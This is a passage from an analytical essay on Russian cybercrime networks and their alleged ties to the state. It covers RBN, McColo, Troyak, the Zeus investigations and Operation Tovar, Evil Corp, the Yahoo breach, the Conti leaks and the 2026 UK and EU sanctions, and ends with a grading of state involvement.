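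On 6 November RBN's addresses vanished from the internet. Jackson said that an insider had given RBN two days' notice and that it was soon running again on addresses registered in a Chinese network. Those sites disappeared after about a day. SOCA claimed to have shut down the replacement systems before RBN could finish moving. China's part in this may have been slight. *RBN as Chinese as Caviar & Borscht* (2007), by the spam-blacklist organisation Spamhaus, found that the new addresses carried Chinese company names but led to the same upstream network as the old ones. Jackson then traced RBN to servers in Turkey, Saudi Arabia and India, among other countries.

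People who followed the case disagreed about the cause. Shadowserver credited the press, with some embarrassment, since researchers had long known about RBN and kept quiet. The anonymous blog RBNexploit argued in *Tracking the Russian Business Network (RBN)* (2007) that RBN had been planning the move since May and that publicity had nothing to do with it. ASIS International reports that the Russian authorities forced the company to close, but Warren was sure there had been no legal crackdown.

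The loss of the carriers fits the timing best. RBN may well have prepared an escape in May and still have left only when forced to in November. If Russian officials did close RBN, they left its operators free to start again. SOCA never obtained a prosecution in Russia, and in 2009 Auld said that RBN seemed to be back in business with a different model.

### McColo and the fall in spam

McColo rented out servers in San Jose, California. Its customers included the operators of Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock, three of the largest spam botnets. Many of these operators spoke Russian. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75 percent of the world's spam to botnets controlled from McColo's servers.

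American police could have entered McColo's premises with a warrant, yet complaints about the company had achieved nothing. *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (Claburn, 2008) recounts that Krebs spent four months collecting evidence from security companies and took it to McColo's two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both withdrew their service, and McColo lost its connection at about 1:30 p.m. on 11 November 2008.

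Spam fell at once, though estimates vary. IronPort, an email security company, saw a drop of more than 40 percent, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008). Claburn reports that spam averaged 11.9 messages a second over the first day, down 60 percent from 30.1 the month before. Google (2009), which filtered email for businesses, measured a 70 percent drop.

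Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, checked the effect at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam dropped there too, while ordinary email held steady, so a general lull in email can't explain the result. He also found that estimates of the drop differed partly because companies counted different messages. The botnets had sent a great deal of mail to addresses that did not exist, and much of their spam came from computers already on blacklists. On some days before the disconnection, the provider had rejected 900,000 messages to non-existent addresses, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day.

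The infected computers still worked, but the spammers had lost contact with them. A bot that had only the address of a server at McColo could not be directed to a new server until the old one was back online. On Saturday 15 November, a reseller of bandwidth connected McColo to the network of Telia, a European carrier, and the bots began sending spam again, according to Spamhaus. Telia cancelled the route within hours, but in that time operators reportedly moved control of their bots to new servers in Russia. The evidence for this move is weaker than the evidence for the fall in spam. McColo's machines were still in San Jose and working four days after the disconnection, so nobody had seized them in that time.

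Spam started to rise again about two weeks after the disconnection. By January, Google had measured a 156 percent increase since November. If spam had fallen to 30 percent of its old level, that increase brought it back to about 77 percent. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) puts the full recovery in the second half of March, four months after the carriers acted. These totals don't show whether McColo's former customers had rebuilt their botnets or competitors had taken over the business.

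### Troyak's search for new carriers

According to Krebs on Security (2010), Troyak was a carrier that connected at least six smaller networks to the internet, and these hosted command servers for Zeus, a program that steals bank logins. The Register (2010) reported that when Troyak lost its own upstream connection on 9 March 2010, about 100 of the 249 Zeus command servers listed by Zeus Tracker, a monitoring project, went offline.

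Troyak found a new carrier the next day. Within 48 hours about 30 of the servers were back, many through RTCOMM, a carrier in Moscow. Over the following week Troyak went from one provider to another as people in the security industry worked to get it disconnected again. Each disconnection made the next contract harder to find, and CIO's *After weeklong fight, rogue ISP Troyak struggles for life* reports that Troyak's reputation was putting carriers off. But about 180 other Zeus command servers were still online, most of them in Russia and Ukraine.

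Roman Hüssy, who ran Zeus Tracker, thought the criminals had probably kept no backup servers elsewhere because they trusted their hosts to be bulletproof. This made even a short reconnection valuable to them, as it had been for McColo's customers. A Zeus Tracker researcher told The Register that once the servers were reachable, criminals could regain control of their botnets and move the stolen data somewhere safer.

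The networks behind Troyak also had other connections to the internet. The security company RSA mapped eight criminal hosting networks surrounded by five carriers, including Troyak, according to eWeek's *RSA Reveals Cyber-crime Infrastructure Behind Zeus Trojan*. RSA suspected this arrangement was meant to keep the eight online at all times. Besides Zeus, the eight hosted servers for Gozi and the Rock phishers, both of which had used RBN in 2007. Criminals sell and copy malware, so different people may have been running the Gozi servers by then. Still, this is some of the best evidence of where RBN's customers went.

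### Why the effect wore off

Later disconnections achieved less than McColo's. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in under a month after the host 3FN went down in 2009, and in two days after Real Host, which RBNexploit believed was run by somebody from the old RBN circle, went down. Google had suspected since early 2009 that spammers were building sturdier botnets, or running them below capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. McColo had also been an unusually good target, because so many large botnets depended on it, and the later hosts may have mattered less.

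A host is easiest to isolate when it has few carriers and they have something to lose. McColo had two, both American, and one reporter was able to persuade both to cut it off. RBN's last carriers were in Britain, where Russian protection did not help it. Richard, of VeriSign, said that carriers seldom look at the traffic they carry but "care when they get in the news."

That pressure works less well on a carrier in Moscow. If a Moscow carrier takes the host's traffic, each foreign network can either block the host's addresses or drop the whole carrier. McPherson said most providers were reluctant to block even a single suspect network, because they could not agree on who should decide and feared complaints from consumer groups. A Russian host with a willing carrier at home can therefore survive considerable foreign pressure, as Aeza did after the United States sanctioned it in 2025.

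By 2010 the anti-spam groups had drawn their own conclusion. According to Google, they stopped concentrating on hosts and went after the botnets directly.

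## The Zeus investigations: failed cooperation in 2010 and a takeover without Russia in 2014

American prosecutors say that Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian from Anapa on the Black Sea, created Zeus, the program whose command servers went offline when Troyak lost its connection in 2010. That year the FBI planned with the Russian and Ukrainian security services to arrest members of the gang around him, but the Russians did not take part. In 2014 the FBI cut him off from a later botnet without Russia's help.

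### How Zeus emptied company accounts

Bogachev created Zeus in 2005 or 2006, as Sandee (2015) recounts in *GameOver ZeuS*, a paper for the Dutch security company Fox-IT. The program recorded what people typed on infected computers. It could also change web pages in the victim's browser before they appeared, for instance by adding a box for a one-time code to a bank's real login page. Bogachev, who called himself Slavik online, sold Zeus to other criminals for thousands of dollars a copy.

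One of his most important customers was Vyacheslav Penchukov, a Ukrainian known as Tank, who ran a crew in Donetsk. Researchers named the crew Jabber Zeus because its version of the program reported stolen logins over Jabber, an instant-messaging system. These messages let the crew log in to a victim's account before a one-time code expired. The crew then sent money to a mule, a person in the victim's country who kept a commission and wired the rest to Eastern Europe. Maksim Yakubets, a Russian known as Aqua, organised the laundering.

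In 2009 the crew stole $415,000 from the treasury of Bullitt County, Kentucky, according to Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021). After the Washington Post wrote about the theft, Penchukov messaged Bogachev about the article, and Yakubets complained that the Post had given away the entire scheme. Their chats appear in Nautilus' *The $100 Million Bot Heist*, an extract from a book by the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff. The FBI later estimated that the gang had stolen $70 million from hundreds of small and medium-sized American businesses in 18 months and tried to steal $220 million, according to Krebs on Security's *Ukraine Detains 5 Individuals Tied to $70 Million in eBanking Heists* (2010).

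### What the three services agreed to do

The FBI's Omaha office started work on the case in 2008. Its best source was the gang's chat server, which agents found and began watching in 2009. According to Nautilus, a server with the gang's chat logs was in Brooklyn, where a local company had leased it to a customer who said he worked for a firm in Moscow. Because that server was in the United States, agents could search it with an American warrant.

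The suspects were in Ukraine and Russia, so the FBI needed the SBU, Ukraine's security service, and the FSB. The fullest account of what followed is MIT Technology Review's *Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine’s failed cybercrime investigation*. It relies heavily on Jim Craig, the agent who led the case, Jason Passwaters, a contractor who worked on it, and an anonymous former SBU officer. The FSB did not answer the magazine's questions, so we don't have Russia's side of the story.

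Four FSB officers came to the first joint meeting, at a hotel in Kyiv, and were friendlier than Craig had expected. They said they wanted to exchange information on hackers and offered to bring FBI agents into Russia for a closer look at suspects. Passwaters then spent much of his time reading the chats and passing information from them to both services.

In June 2010 about 20 officers from several countries met at a residence of the SBU's director outside Kyiv. They agreed that police in the United States, Britain, Ukraine, Russia and the Netherlands would make simultaneous arrests on 29 September. The SBU would detain Penchukov and his crew, and the Americans expected the FSB to raid Yakubets's home in Moscow.

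Early in the investigation, the Russians had already steered the FBI away from discovering that Slavik was Bogachev. Craig later said he had known they would play such games.

### The raids of September 2010

Craig and four colleagues took the train to Donetsk and waited while the SBU kept postponing the operation. The SBU said its officers were following Penchukov between his flat and the city's nightclubs, then said they had lost him. When the raids began, the Americans had to stand outside each flat until the SBU let them in. Penchukov's flat was empty and oddly clean. Craig thought nobody had been there for days, although the surveillance team had recently reported that Penchukov was at home.

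About 50 SBU officers carried out eight searches and detained five people on 30 September, according to the FBI statement that SecurityWeek published. (MIT Technology Review puts the raids in early October, but the FBI announced the detentions on 1 October, so 30 September is probably right.) None of the five was held for long. Ukraine, like Russia, does not extradite its citizens.

The FSB did not respond that day, though the SBU tried to reach FSB officers and the FBI telephoned the American embassy in Moscow. "We got ghosted," Craig said. It is unclear when the FSB decided to withdraw, because no one has described its contacts with the Americans between the summer planning and the raids. A few weeks later the Russians carried out a search in Moscow aimed at Yakubets, but Craig says they shared only a fraction of what the FBI had asked for.

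Police elsewhere arrested dozens of people, mostly low-level helpers, including some friends of Penchukov who had moved money out of England. The United States detained 20 people, 11 of them Russian students, whom news reports described as underlings looking for easy money (Krainova, *Russian 'Hackers' Busted by FBI*, 2010). Bogachev, Penchukov and Yakubets escaped, and Yakubets went on to lead the gang Evil Corp.

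### Who leaked the investigation?

In April 2010, Passwaters was reading the gang's chats when another hacker warned Penchukov that the FBI was watching and said he had seen the logs. Penchukov was frightened, but he and his crew only changed their nicknames and kept using the same server for another month.

The FBI suspected a corrupt Ukrainian. The former SBU officer agrees, and says the wording of the gang's conversation seemed to come straight from a case file. Some Ukrainian officials also blamed the failed raids on Alexander Khodakovsky, who commanded the SBU special unit that led them and could have told suspects when to expect a search. Khodakovsky joined the Russian-backed separatists in 2014, which is weak evidence about what he did in 2010, though it makes the accusation easy to believe.

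A son of Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's president at the time, was godfather to Penchukov's daughter. The former SBU officer says that Penchukov used his contacts to have the case against him moved to the Donetsk office, which dropped it. So the operation might have missed him even if the FSB had kept every promise.

The April leak could also have come from elsewhere. The FSB had received information from the chats too, and Krebs on Security's *FBI* (2015) mentions a source outside the police who had hacked the gang's chat server in 2009. But the person who warned Penchukov knew about the FBI's involvement, which points to someone close to the investigation.

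There is better evidence of an FSB leak in the case of Roman Seleznev, the card thief later arrested in the Maldives. In 2009 American agents went to Moscow and told the FSB about his online identity. A month later he announced his retirement and deleted his profiles. American prosecutors think the FSB probably tipped him off, and he told an associate that the FSB protected him, according to Recorded Future. Milan Patel, a former chief technology officer of the FBI's cyber division, described a pattern in which the Americans would name a suspect, who would vanish and later turn up working for the Russian government.

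Patel's remark would explain the FSB's silence in 2010, but so would a disagreement inside the Russian state. Sergei Mikhailov, deputy head of the FSB's information security centre, told a Recorded Future source that "cold warriors" in the Kremlin disliked his agency's work with the Americans and that the cooperation might not last. A Russian court later sentenced him to 22 years for treason, after prosecutors accused him of passing secrets to the FBI. An FSB officer might well have wanted to help in 2010 and then decided against it.

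### Bogachev's private botnet

In late 2010 Bogachev announced that he would stop supporting Zeus and that the author of a rival program would look after his customers. But he kept working with the Jabber Zeus group on a private version, which had become GameOver Zeus by September 2011.

The group called itself the Business Club and had more than 50 members. Bogachev and one other man ran it, and new members typically paid a fee and a share of their profits. Sandee found that members could add their own attacks on banks and other services in any country except Russia, which fits the rule against attacking Russian targets.

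When a bookkeeper at an American company logged in to its bank, the malware captured her password and one-time code and showed her a fake page asking her to wait. Meanwhile a member of the gang logged in to the real account and prepared a transfer. If the bank asked him for another code, he asked her for it on the fake page and copied her answer. Some of the largest sums went to companies the gang's associates had set up in two Chinese border towns near Vladivostok. One transfer was for $6.9 million, according to *Deputy Attorney General James Cole Delivers Remarks at Press Conference* from June 2014.

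### Why there was no single server to seize

Disconnecting McColo had worked for a few weeks because the spam botnets depended on command servers there. In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected computers pass instructions to each other instead. Each one keeps a list of others and regularly checks them for new instructions, so an instruction the operator gives to a few machines spreads to the rest. Stolen data travels back in a similar way. If police disconnect any one machine, the computers that were connected to it use others. GameOver Zeus accepted new instructions only if they were digitally signed with a secret key, and Bogachev issued them, so investigators could not order the malware to delete itself.

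The gang still needed servers to store stolen data and manage the fraud. It used up to 27 sets of them, including some for testing, behind several layers of relays. A bulletproof host supplied the machines with replaceable addresses, which belonged to other networks, and forwarded the traffic.

Bogachev also had a fallback. Every week, a formula in the malware produced the same list of 1,000 domain names on every infected computer, and the computers tried each name in turn. He had to register only one of them to regain contact with the whole botnet. The names ended in .com, .net, .org, .biz, .info or .ru.

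### How Operation Tovar took over the network

The FBI and its partners had to block both routes at once, because Bogachev could have used either one to recover the other. They did so at the end of May 2014, in Operation Tovar.

Researchers took the malware apart to find the formula, so the FBI could work out each week's 1,000 names in advance. A federal court in Pittsburgh then ordered the American domain registries to direct those names to a government server. The court had no power over the .ru registry, so it ordered American internet providers to block requests for the .ru names on the list. That order did not bind providers abroad, where about three quarters of the infected computers were, so a .ru name was probably Bogachev's best chance of regaining control of them.

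The peer-to-peer network was harder, and the public court papers leave out much of what the investigators did. A computer in such a network generally learns about others from the machines it already talks to. An outsider who can imitate one of those machines can send out false addresses until the infected computers contact only servers the outsider controls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, the court allowed investigators to redirect the computers' automatic requests to substitute servers. These servers recorded the address of every computer that contacted them, and the authorities shared the addresses so that providers could help the owners remove the malware. The department says nobody looked at the contents of the victims' computers.

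Police also seized servers in several countries, including Canada, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The list of participants included Ukraine but not Russia. Unnamed sources told Recorded Future that Russia may have joined the operation and pulled out at the last minute, much as in 2010, but nobody has confirmed this.

The redirection left the malware on people's machines. By 11 July the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31 percent, according to Nautilus, but those still infected were no longer much use to Bogachev. A new version of the malware without the peer-to-peer network appeared after the takeover and soon disappeared. Sandee suspects that Bogachev gave away the code as a distraction. In Sandee's view, Microsoft's legal action against the botnet in 2012 had done it no harm and had alerted the gang to what researchers knew.

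### The size of the damage

The Justice Department cited an estimate of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers, about a quarter of them in the United States. Sandee gives an average of about 200,000 active at any moment. Both figures may be right, because computers are switched off at night and owners gradually clean or discard them.

American officials put the losses at more than $100 million. Cole said this covered only American victims and that the worldwide total was unknown. Nobody had kept a combined count for all the countries where the gang stole.

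In 2013 the gang also began to use the botnet to spread CryptoLocker, an early and very successful kind of ransomware that typically demanded several hundred dollars. By April 2014 it had infected more than 234,000 computers, about half of them American. Estimates of its income vary widely. One analysis of Bitcoin payments found about $27 million in two months of 2013, while Sandee says victims paid about $3 million in all. The larger sum may be too high, because tracing can wrongly count other money as ransoms, but the published figures don't settle it. Police seized CryptoLocker's command servers in a separate operation at the same time as the 2014 botnet takeover.

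### Searches for secret documents

Fox-IT found that somebody had also searched infected computers for government secrets. Some of the searches in Georgia used the email addresses of officials in the foreign intelligence service and the interior ministry. Searches in Turkey were for secret papers on Syria, Russian mercenaries and arms deliveries. Others were for information from members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. After Ukraine got a more pro-Western government in 2014, one botnet previously used for bank fraud searched many Ukrainian machines for political material. The slides in *Gameover Zeus*, by Sandee, Werner and Peterson, include a search that combined "intelligence" with Krasnodar, the Russian region where Bogachev lived.

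These searches are hard to explain as ordinary bank fraud, because their subjects would all have interested Russian intelligence. Bogachev had set up the relevant servers and had full access to them, so he very likely at least knew about the spying. The searches probably began before GameOver Zeus appeared in 2011, while the gang was still using the previous version.

The searches do not show who chose the keywords or who received the results. Bogachev could have followed orders from an intelligence officer, offered the material himself in exchange for protection, or sold it. Sandee says the idea of state protection is speculation, but news reports have made stronger claims. For example, Computertrends' *GameOver ZeuS criminals spied on Turkey, Georgia, Ukraine and OPEC*, which covers a talk by Sandee and his two colleagues, says the gang spied on behalf of Russia.

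Other evidence points to the state, though most of it comes from Russia's opponents. Ukraine's interior ministry said that Bogachev worked under the supervision of a special FSB unit. Meduza's *America's hunt for Russian hackers* (2017) relays a New York Times report that Russian authorities were "looking over his shoulder" and searching the same computers. The FSB knew of him by then, since American officers had told it about Slavik during their joint work. But Recorded Future concludes that nobody can currently establish the connection definitively. On this evidence, it seems likely to me that the state used the botnet, but not that it directed the bank thefts.

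### Bogachev stayed in Russia

A grand jury in Pittsburgh charged Bogachev with 14 counts, including bank fraud and money laundering. The evidence identifying him looks strong. The FBI had found a list of stolen transfers on a British server, and the entries it checked matched what victims and banks reported. An email account linked to Zeus led to his name and a home address in the Krasnodar region. Internet addresses used to open that account also appeared in the logs of the gang's servers. He has never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

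In February 2015 the United States offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, a record for a cybercriminal at the time. Russian law forbids his extradition, but Russian prosecutors could have charged him themselves, and an American press release had made his name and home town public in June 2014. He was still free in July 2021, according to MIT Technology Review, and no arrest appears to have been reported since.

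Penchukov was also free in 2021, but he later left Ukraine. Swiss police arrested him in Geneva in 2022, and an American court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2024.

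## Evil Corp and Conti: protection by the security services

Bogachev's ties to Russian intelligence remain unproven, but Western governments are more definite about his former partner Maksim Yakubets, who arranged the laundering of the Zeus money. They say he went on to run a gang that hacked and spied for the Russian intelligence services. If they are right, the state used some criminals as well as ignoring their crimes, and some officials had their own reasons to keep them out of prison.

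### The American case against Evil Corp

Yakubets and other former members of Bogachev's Business Club formed Evil Corp in 2014. The National Crime Agency's *Evil Corp* (2024) describes a family business in Moscow that included Yakubets's father, brother and two cousins and had offices in two cafés. The group's main product was Dridex, a program that stole bank logins much as Zeus had. Dridex brought in more than $100 million from victims in over 40 countries, according to FinCEN's *Treasury Sanctions Evil Corp, the Russia-Based Cybercriminal Group Behind Dridex Malware*. From 2017 the group also used Dridex to plant ransomware.

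On 5 December 2019 the United States unsealed a Pittsburgh indictment accusing Yakubets and his administrator, Igor Turashev, of the Dridex thefts, and a Nebraska complaint charging Yakubets over his part in the earlier Zeus thefts. The State Department offered $5 million for information leading to Yakubets's arrest or conviction, exceeding its previous record, the reward for Bogachev. The US Treasury also sanctioned 17 people and seven organisations, freezing any property they had within American jurisdiction and forbidding Americans to deal with them.

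The allegation that Yakubets worked for Russian intelligence comes from the US Treasury's sanctions announcement, which a blogger reposted with the Justice Department's announcement as *Russian National Charged with Decade-Long Series of Hacking and Bank Fraud* (2019). The Treasury says that he was working for the FSB as of 2017, that his projects for the state included obtaining confidential documents by hacking, and that by April 2018 he was in the process of getting an FSB licence to work with classified information. The Justice Department's summary of the criminal charges mentions only theft and fraud. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, attributes the accusation of "direct assistance" to the indictment, but the wording is the Treasury's. A prosecutor has to prove a charge to a jury, whereas the Treasury can impose sanctions partly on classified evidence.

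The licence is the most telling detail, because a criminal who only bribes an officer doesn't need permission to handle state secrets. Applying for one would suggest regular work for the state, but the Treasury has not published the application or said whether the FSB approved it.

Oddly, the Justice Department listed Russia among the countries whose police helped with the two prosecutions. The FBI's deputy director, David Bowdich, called the Russians "helpful to a point," according to The Moscow Times (2019). Perhaps the Russian police answered an American request without consulting the FSB, or perhaps the Russian government handed over only information that couldn't harm Yakubets. The American announcements don't describe the help, so it's hard to say.

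### Yakubets's father-in-law

The best-documented link between Yakubets and the security services is his marriage. In 2017 he married Alyona Benderskaya at a lavish ceremony outside Moscow, and RFE/RL found photographs and videos of it. Meduza then searched public databases for the bride and reported in *The FSB's personal hackers* (2019) that a woman with her exact name was a co-owner or executive of seven organisations. Three of them had ties to Eduard Benderskiy, a former FSB special operations officer. Her patronymic, Eduardovna, also indicated that her father's first name was Eduard. Meduza concluded that Benderskiy was Yakubets's father-in-law, and the British and American governments confirmed this in October 2024.

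The National Crime Agency's account of what Benderskiy did is much harder to check. The agency describes him as a former high-ranking official of Vympel, a secretive FSB unit. It also cites reporting by Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, which linked him to assassinations abroad. He allegedly used his contacts to help Evil Corp develop relationships with intelligence officials. The agency says that after the December 2019 sanctions, he gave senior members security and made sure that the Russian authorities did not pursue them.

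The same paper says that before 2019 the intelligence services had tasked Evil Corp with cyber-attacks and espionage against NATO allies. It names no target, date or officer. Its sources include police intelligence, assessments by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, private companies and public material, but it doesn't say which source supports which claim. The paper is more cautious about Yakubets's ties to officials of the FSB, the SVR (foreign intelligence) and the GRU (military intelligence). It says he was "developing or seeking to develop" these relationships, so some of the officials may have turned him down.

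The US Treasury described another connection in October 2024. According to the Kyiv Independent's *US sanctions Russia-based cybercrime group Evil Corp*, the Treasury called Yakubets's job at a company named NIK a cover for his criminal work, and said that a son of Yury Chaika, Russia's prosecutor general until 2020, had helped to set up NIK. Knowing Chaika would have been useful to Yakubets, for whom the US had offered a reward, but a job at the company doesn't show that Chaika knew about him.

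In 2021, BBC reporters found Yakubets's father at a former home of his son. He passionately defended his son and said he was innocent himself, according to the BBC's *UK reveals father and son at heart of Evil Corp hackers*. The National Crime Agency now accuses the father of helping to launder the gang's money.

Evil Corp's business suffered despite Benderskiy's alleged protection. American victims could no longer lawfully pay the gang, so it stopped using Dridex and kept releasing its ransomware under new names. This sometimes worked, and one victim of a version called Phoenix Locker paid $40 million, the largest recorded ransom at the time. But members became suspicious of each other, gave up their online accounts and restricted their movements. By 2022, some remaining members were working as affiliates of other groups, including LockBit.

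### Alexsey Belan and the Yahoo breach

American prosecutors made their claim about the FSB in a criminal indictment in the case of Alexsey Belan. The United States had charged Belan, a Latvian-born Russian, in 2012 and 2013 with breaking into online retailers. Police in a European country arrested him in 2013 at American request, but he escaped to Russia before they could extradite him.

The FSB could have detained him there. Instead, according to the indictment that American prosecutors unsealed in March 2017, two FSB officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, used him to break into the email provider Yahoo. Both worked for the FSB's information security centre, which was the FBI's usual contact in Moscow on computer crime. Sergei Mikhailov was the centre's deputy head.

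In late 2014, prosecutors say, Belan copied at least part of Yahoo's user database, with information on more than 500 million accounts. The copy included the data needed to forge cookies, small files that websites use to recognize a browser that has already logged in. The conspirators could then open mailboxes without passwords. They allegedly did this to more than 6,500 accounts, including those of Russian journalists and of Russian and U.S. officials. When a target used another email provider, the officers paid Karim Baratov, a hacker in Canada, to break into the account.

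Belan also used his access to make money. He searched mailboxes for credit card and gift card numbers and collected the contacts of at least 30 million accounts for a spam scheme. The indictment says the officers gave him sensitive FSB information that would have helped him avoid detection by foreign police. On this account, Belan used his hacking skills for the FSB and got protection and a chance to steal for himself.

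The evidence in the Yahoo case is better than for Evil Corp because a court has tested a small part of it. Baratov pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to five years in prison, although his lawyers said he had not known that his customer was the FSB. The other three defendants never faced an American court, and the Kremlin denied any official FSB involvement. Russia did imprison Dokuchaev, but for treason, in the same affair as Mikhailov. He had been in custody since December 2016, three months before the United States announced the Yahoo charges.

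### The leaked chats of Conti and TrickBot

TrickBot began as a program for stealing bank logins, and members of the gang behind it later developed the Conti ransomware. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Conti gang declared its full support for the Russian government and threatened to retaliate against anyone who attacked Russia online. Two days later, a Ukrainian with access to the gang's systems began publishing its internal chats on Twitter. The first release had about 60,000 messages, and later ones brought the total to nearly 170,000, dating from mid-2020 to February 2022 with some gaps. In March, another anonymous account published roughly 250,000 messages from TrickBot members. The two collections involve many of the same people and may overlap.

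Several checks suggested that the Conti chats were genuine. The news site BleepingComputer compared them with internal conversations it had already seen about an attack on the photo company Shutterfly. Vitali Kremez, a researcher who had tracked the gang for years, also judged the Conti chats authentic. Members also mentioned cryptocurrency addresses, and payments to these are publicly visible. It would have been very hard to forge more than a year of chatter that agreed with all this. Still, the checks only show that gang members wrote the messages, and a criminal who tells colleagues about his friends in the FSB may be trying to impress them.

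The messages about intelligence work come mainly from a senior member called Professor. Recorded Future reports that he provided a list for the GRU to review, which some researchers think contained past victims that the GRU could target again. He also knew that his "paying" contacts in the SVR wanted information about COVID-19. It isn't clear whether they paid him as an informant or he bribed them to leave him alone. Three other senior members, Target, Silver and Brooks, also discussed relationships with Russian intelligence.

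Two of Conti's targets would have interested the Russian state more than they would interest an extortionist. One was Bellingcat, which had identified the FSB officers who followed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. Conti supposedly went after people in Bellingcat's network for the FSB. Christo Grozev, then Bellingcat's lead Russia investigator, said after the leak that an anonymous source had already warned him of such an attack by a criminal group acting on an FSB order. His account supports the claim, unless the source was a gang member repeating the same story. The other target was Academi, the American military contractor formerly called Blackwater. Conti broke into it in July 2020, and its files seem to have reached the Russian government, but Recorded Future could not tell whether an officer had asked for them or a gang member had acted out of patriotism.

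These exchanges are a tiny part of the leak. Most of the chats are about business matters such as wages, recruitment, tests against antivirus programs and which victims could afford to pay. The key findings of Recorded Future's report claim "direct, tasking-level coordination" between gang leaders and intermediaries for Russian intelligence, but the body of the report calls the evidence of tasks anecdotal and says the officials are unknown. The body's description seems right. But an intelligence officer probably wouldn't send instructions through a gang's chat server, so the small number of messages doesn't show that there was little contact.

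The chats also suggest that some gang members thought the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware, but that the ordinary police were on the Americans' side. Recorded Future reports an unnamed researcher's claim that a member of parliament from Perm flew to Dubai with Conti members on private planes, and infers that he was probably protecting them. That inference is weak, because sharing a flight is not evidence of protection.

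### The identity and status of Stern

The leader of both gangs called himself Stern. In May 2025, German police identified him as Vitaly Kovalev, a 36-year-old Russian, during Operation Endgame, an international campaign against ransomware suppliers. The United States and Britain had sanctioned Kovalev in 2023 as a senior TrickBot member known as Bentley. According to The Hacker News, Chainalysis found that wallets associated with Stern had received more than $300 million in ransom payments, and believes this was only his personal share. His wallets also had transactions with BitPaymer, Evil Corp's first ransomware. This fits the National Crime Agency's statement that Kovalev and Yakubets had both belonged to the Business Club.

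The evidence that Kovalev worked with the state is weak. The National Crime Agency says he "had a relationship" with the intelligence services but doesn't say what kind. Recorded Future relies on leaked chats from another ransomware group, BlackBasta, in which a developer called Chuck claimed that TrickBot's leader, Bentley, had links to the FSB. But Recorded Future lists Bentley as an alias of two men, Kovalev and Maksim Galochkin. Chuck's description of Bentley as the leader fits Kovalev better, although Chuck may only have been repeating gossip.

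The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) lists Kovalev as Stern and accuses him of being responsible for ransomware attacks on hospitals, banks and other targets, but doesn't mention a tie to the Russian state. Anyone listed can challenge the listing in the EU's courts, so the Council has a reason to leave out claims it can't support with evidence.

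Kovalev appears to be free. As of October 2025, Recorded Future had not observed Russian law enforcement taking any action against him. The EU regulation lists his home address in St Petersburg, including the flat number.

### The British and European sanctions of July 2026

Kovalev's listing was part of the first cyber sanctions that Britain and the EU adopted in parallel, on 13 July 2026. Britain listed 24 people and organisations, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. The EU listed nine people and four organisations, its largest package of cyber sanctions so far.

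The most specific accusations concern Unit 29155 of the GRU. The Council says one of the unit's members, Evgeniy Bashev, owned Impuls, a small company registered at a flat in Rostov-on-Don. Impuls allegedly handled payments and servers for the unit's attacks and allowed it to work with outside hackers through a firm with no formal connection to the state. Another member, Roman Puntus, recruited and supervised hackers. The British government says the unit and its criminal associates recruited at universities across Russia. The UK government's earlier *Profile* (2025) describes the unit's hackers as "ill-disciplined" and mostly young recruits under experienced handlers.

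These accusations are easier to check than those about Evil Corp, because the EU regulation gives the company's registration number and its owner's name. They are also about the GRU hiring hackers for its own attacks, whereas Evil Corp was a profitable gang that allegedly did some work for the state.

The British statement also says that Russia spied on targets around the world using passwords stolen with Lumma Stealer, a program its makers rent to other criminals. Intelligence officers could have bought these passwords on a criminal market without the makers knowing. The EU sanctioned two of Lumma's alleged sellers and mentioned espionage campaigns in its reasons, but did not accuse either man of working for Russia.

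Britain and the EU also made broader claims. Britain said that Russian agencies had "tasked cybercriminals to collect intelligence" for military and foreign policy purposes, but didn't name the criminals. The EU's foreign policy chief said in EEAS's *Cyber / Russia* that some criminals, activists and companies act under Russia's "instructions, direction or control." These are the terms used in international law to define when a state is responsible for what private people do. If a ransomware gang's attacks met that description, Moscow could no longer dismiss them as private crime that falls outside the norm on the use of territory. But the statement doesn't name the groups. EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) is vaguer still, because it also covers people who act "in support of" Russia's strategic objectives, which could include a hacker who never spoke to an official.

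### Four grades of state involvement

The ties in these cases range from a government post to no known contact at all.

| Grade | Meaning | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct employment | The person holds a state post or works regularly for an agency | Bashev and Puntus of the GRU |
| Occasional tasks | An agency gives a criminal particular jobs, and he otherwise works for himself | Belan |
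| Personal protection | An official shields a particular criminal from the authorities | Yakubets, allegedly through Benderskiy |
| Mere tolerance | The authorities leave a criminal alone and have no known tie to him | Turashev, Yakubets's former administrator |

Turashev fell out with Yakubets in 2019 and led his own ransomware group. In December 2022, three years after his American indictment, he and his company came third in a programming contest organised by the mercenary company Wagner. He evidently wasn't hiding, but that doesn't show that anyone was protecting him.

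Recorded Future uses a similar scale of direct, indirect and tacit ties, but it reads too much into a lack of serious punishment, which it treats as a frequent sign of approval. The police also leave criminals alone when no victim has complained or the case doesn't interest them. It is safer to assume mere tolerance until there is evidence of something more, and there is none for most people who worked for TrickBot and Conti. Professor probably belongs in the same grade as Belan, though the evidence is weaker, and Kovalev could belong in any of the last three grades.

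Yakubets is the hardest to classify. If the Treasury is right about the licence, he was close to being an FSB contractor, and if the National Crime Agency is right, his gang also carried out tasks for the state and had a powerful protector. Public records support only the family tie, which might be enough to explain why nobody arrested him after 2019. Benderskiy had an obvious reason to protect his son-in-law, even if Evil Corp never stole a document for the state.

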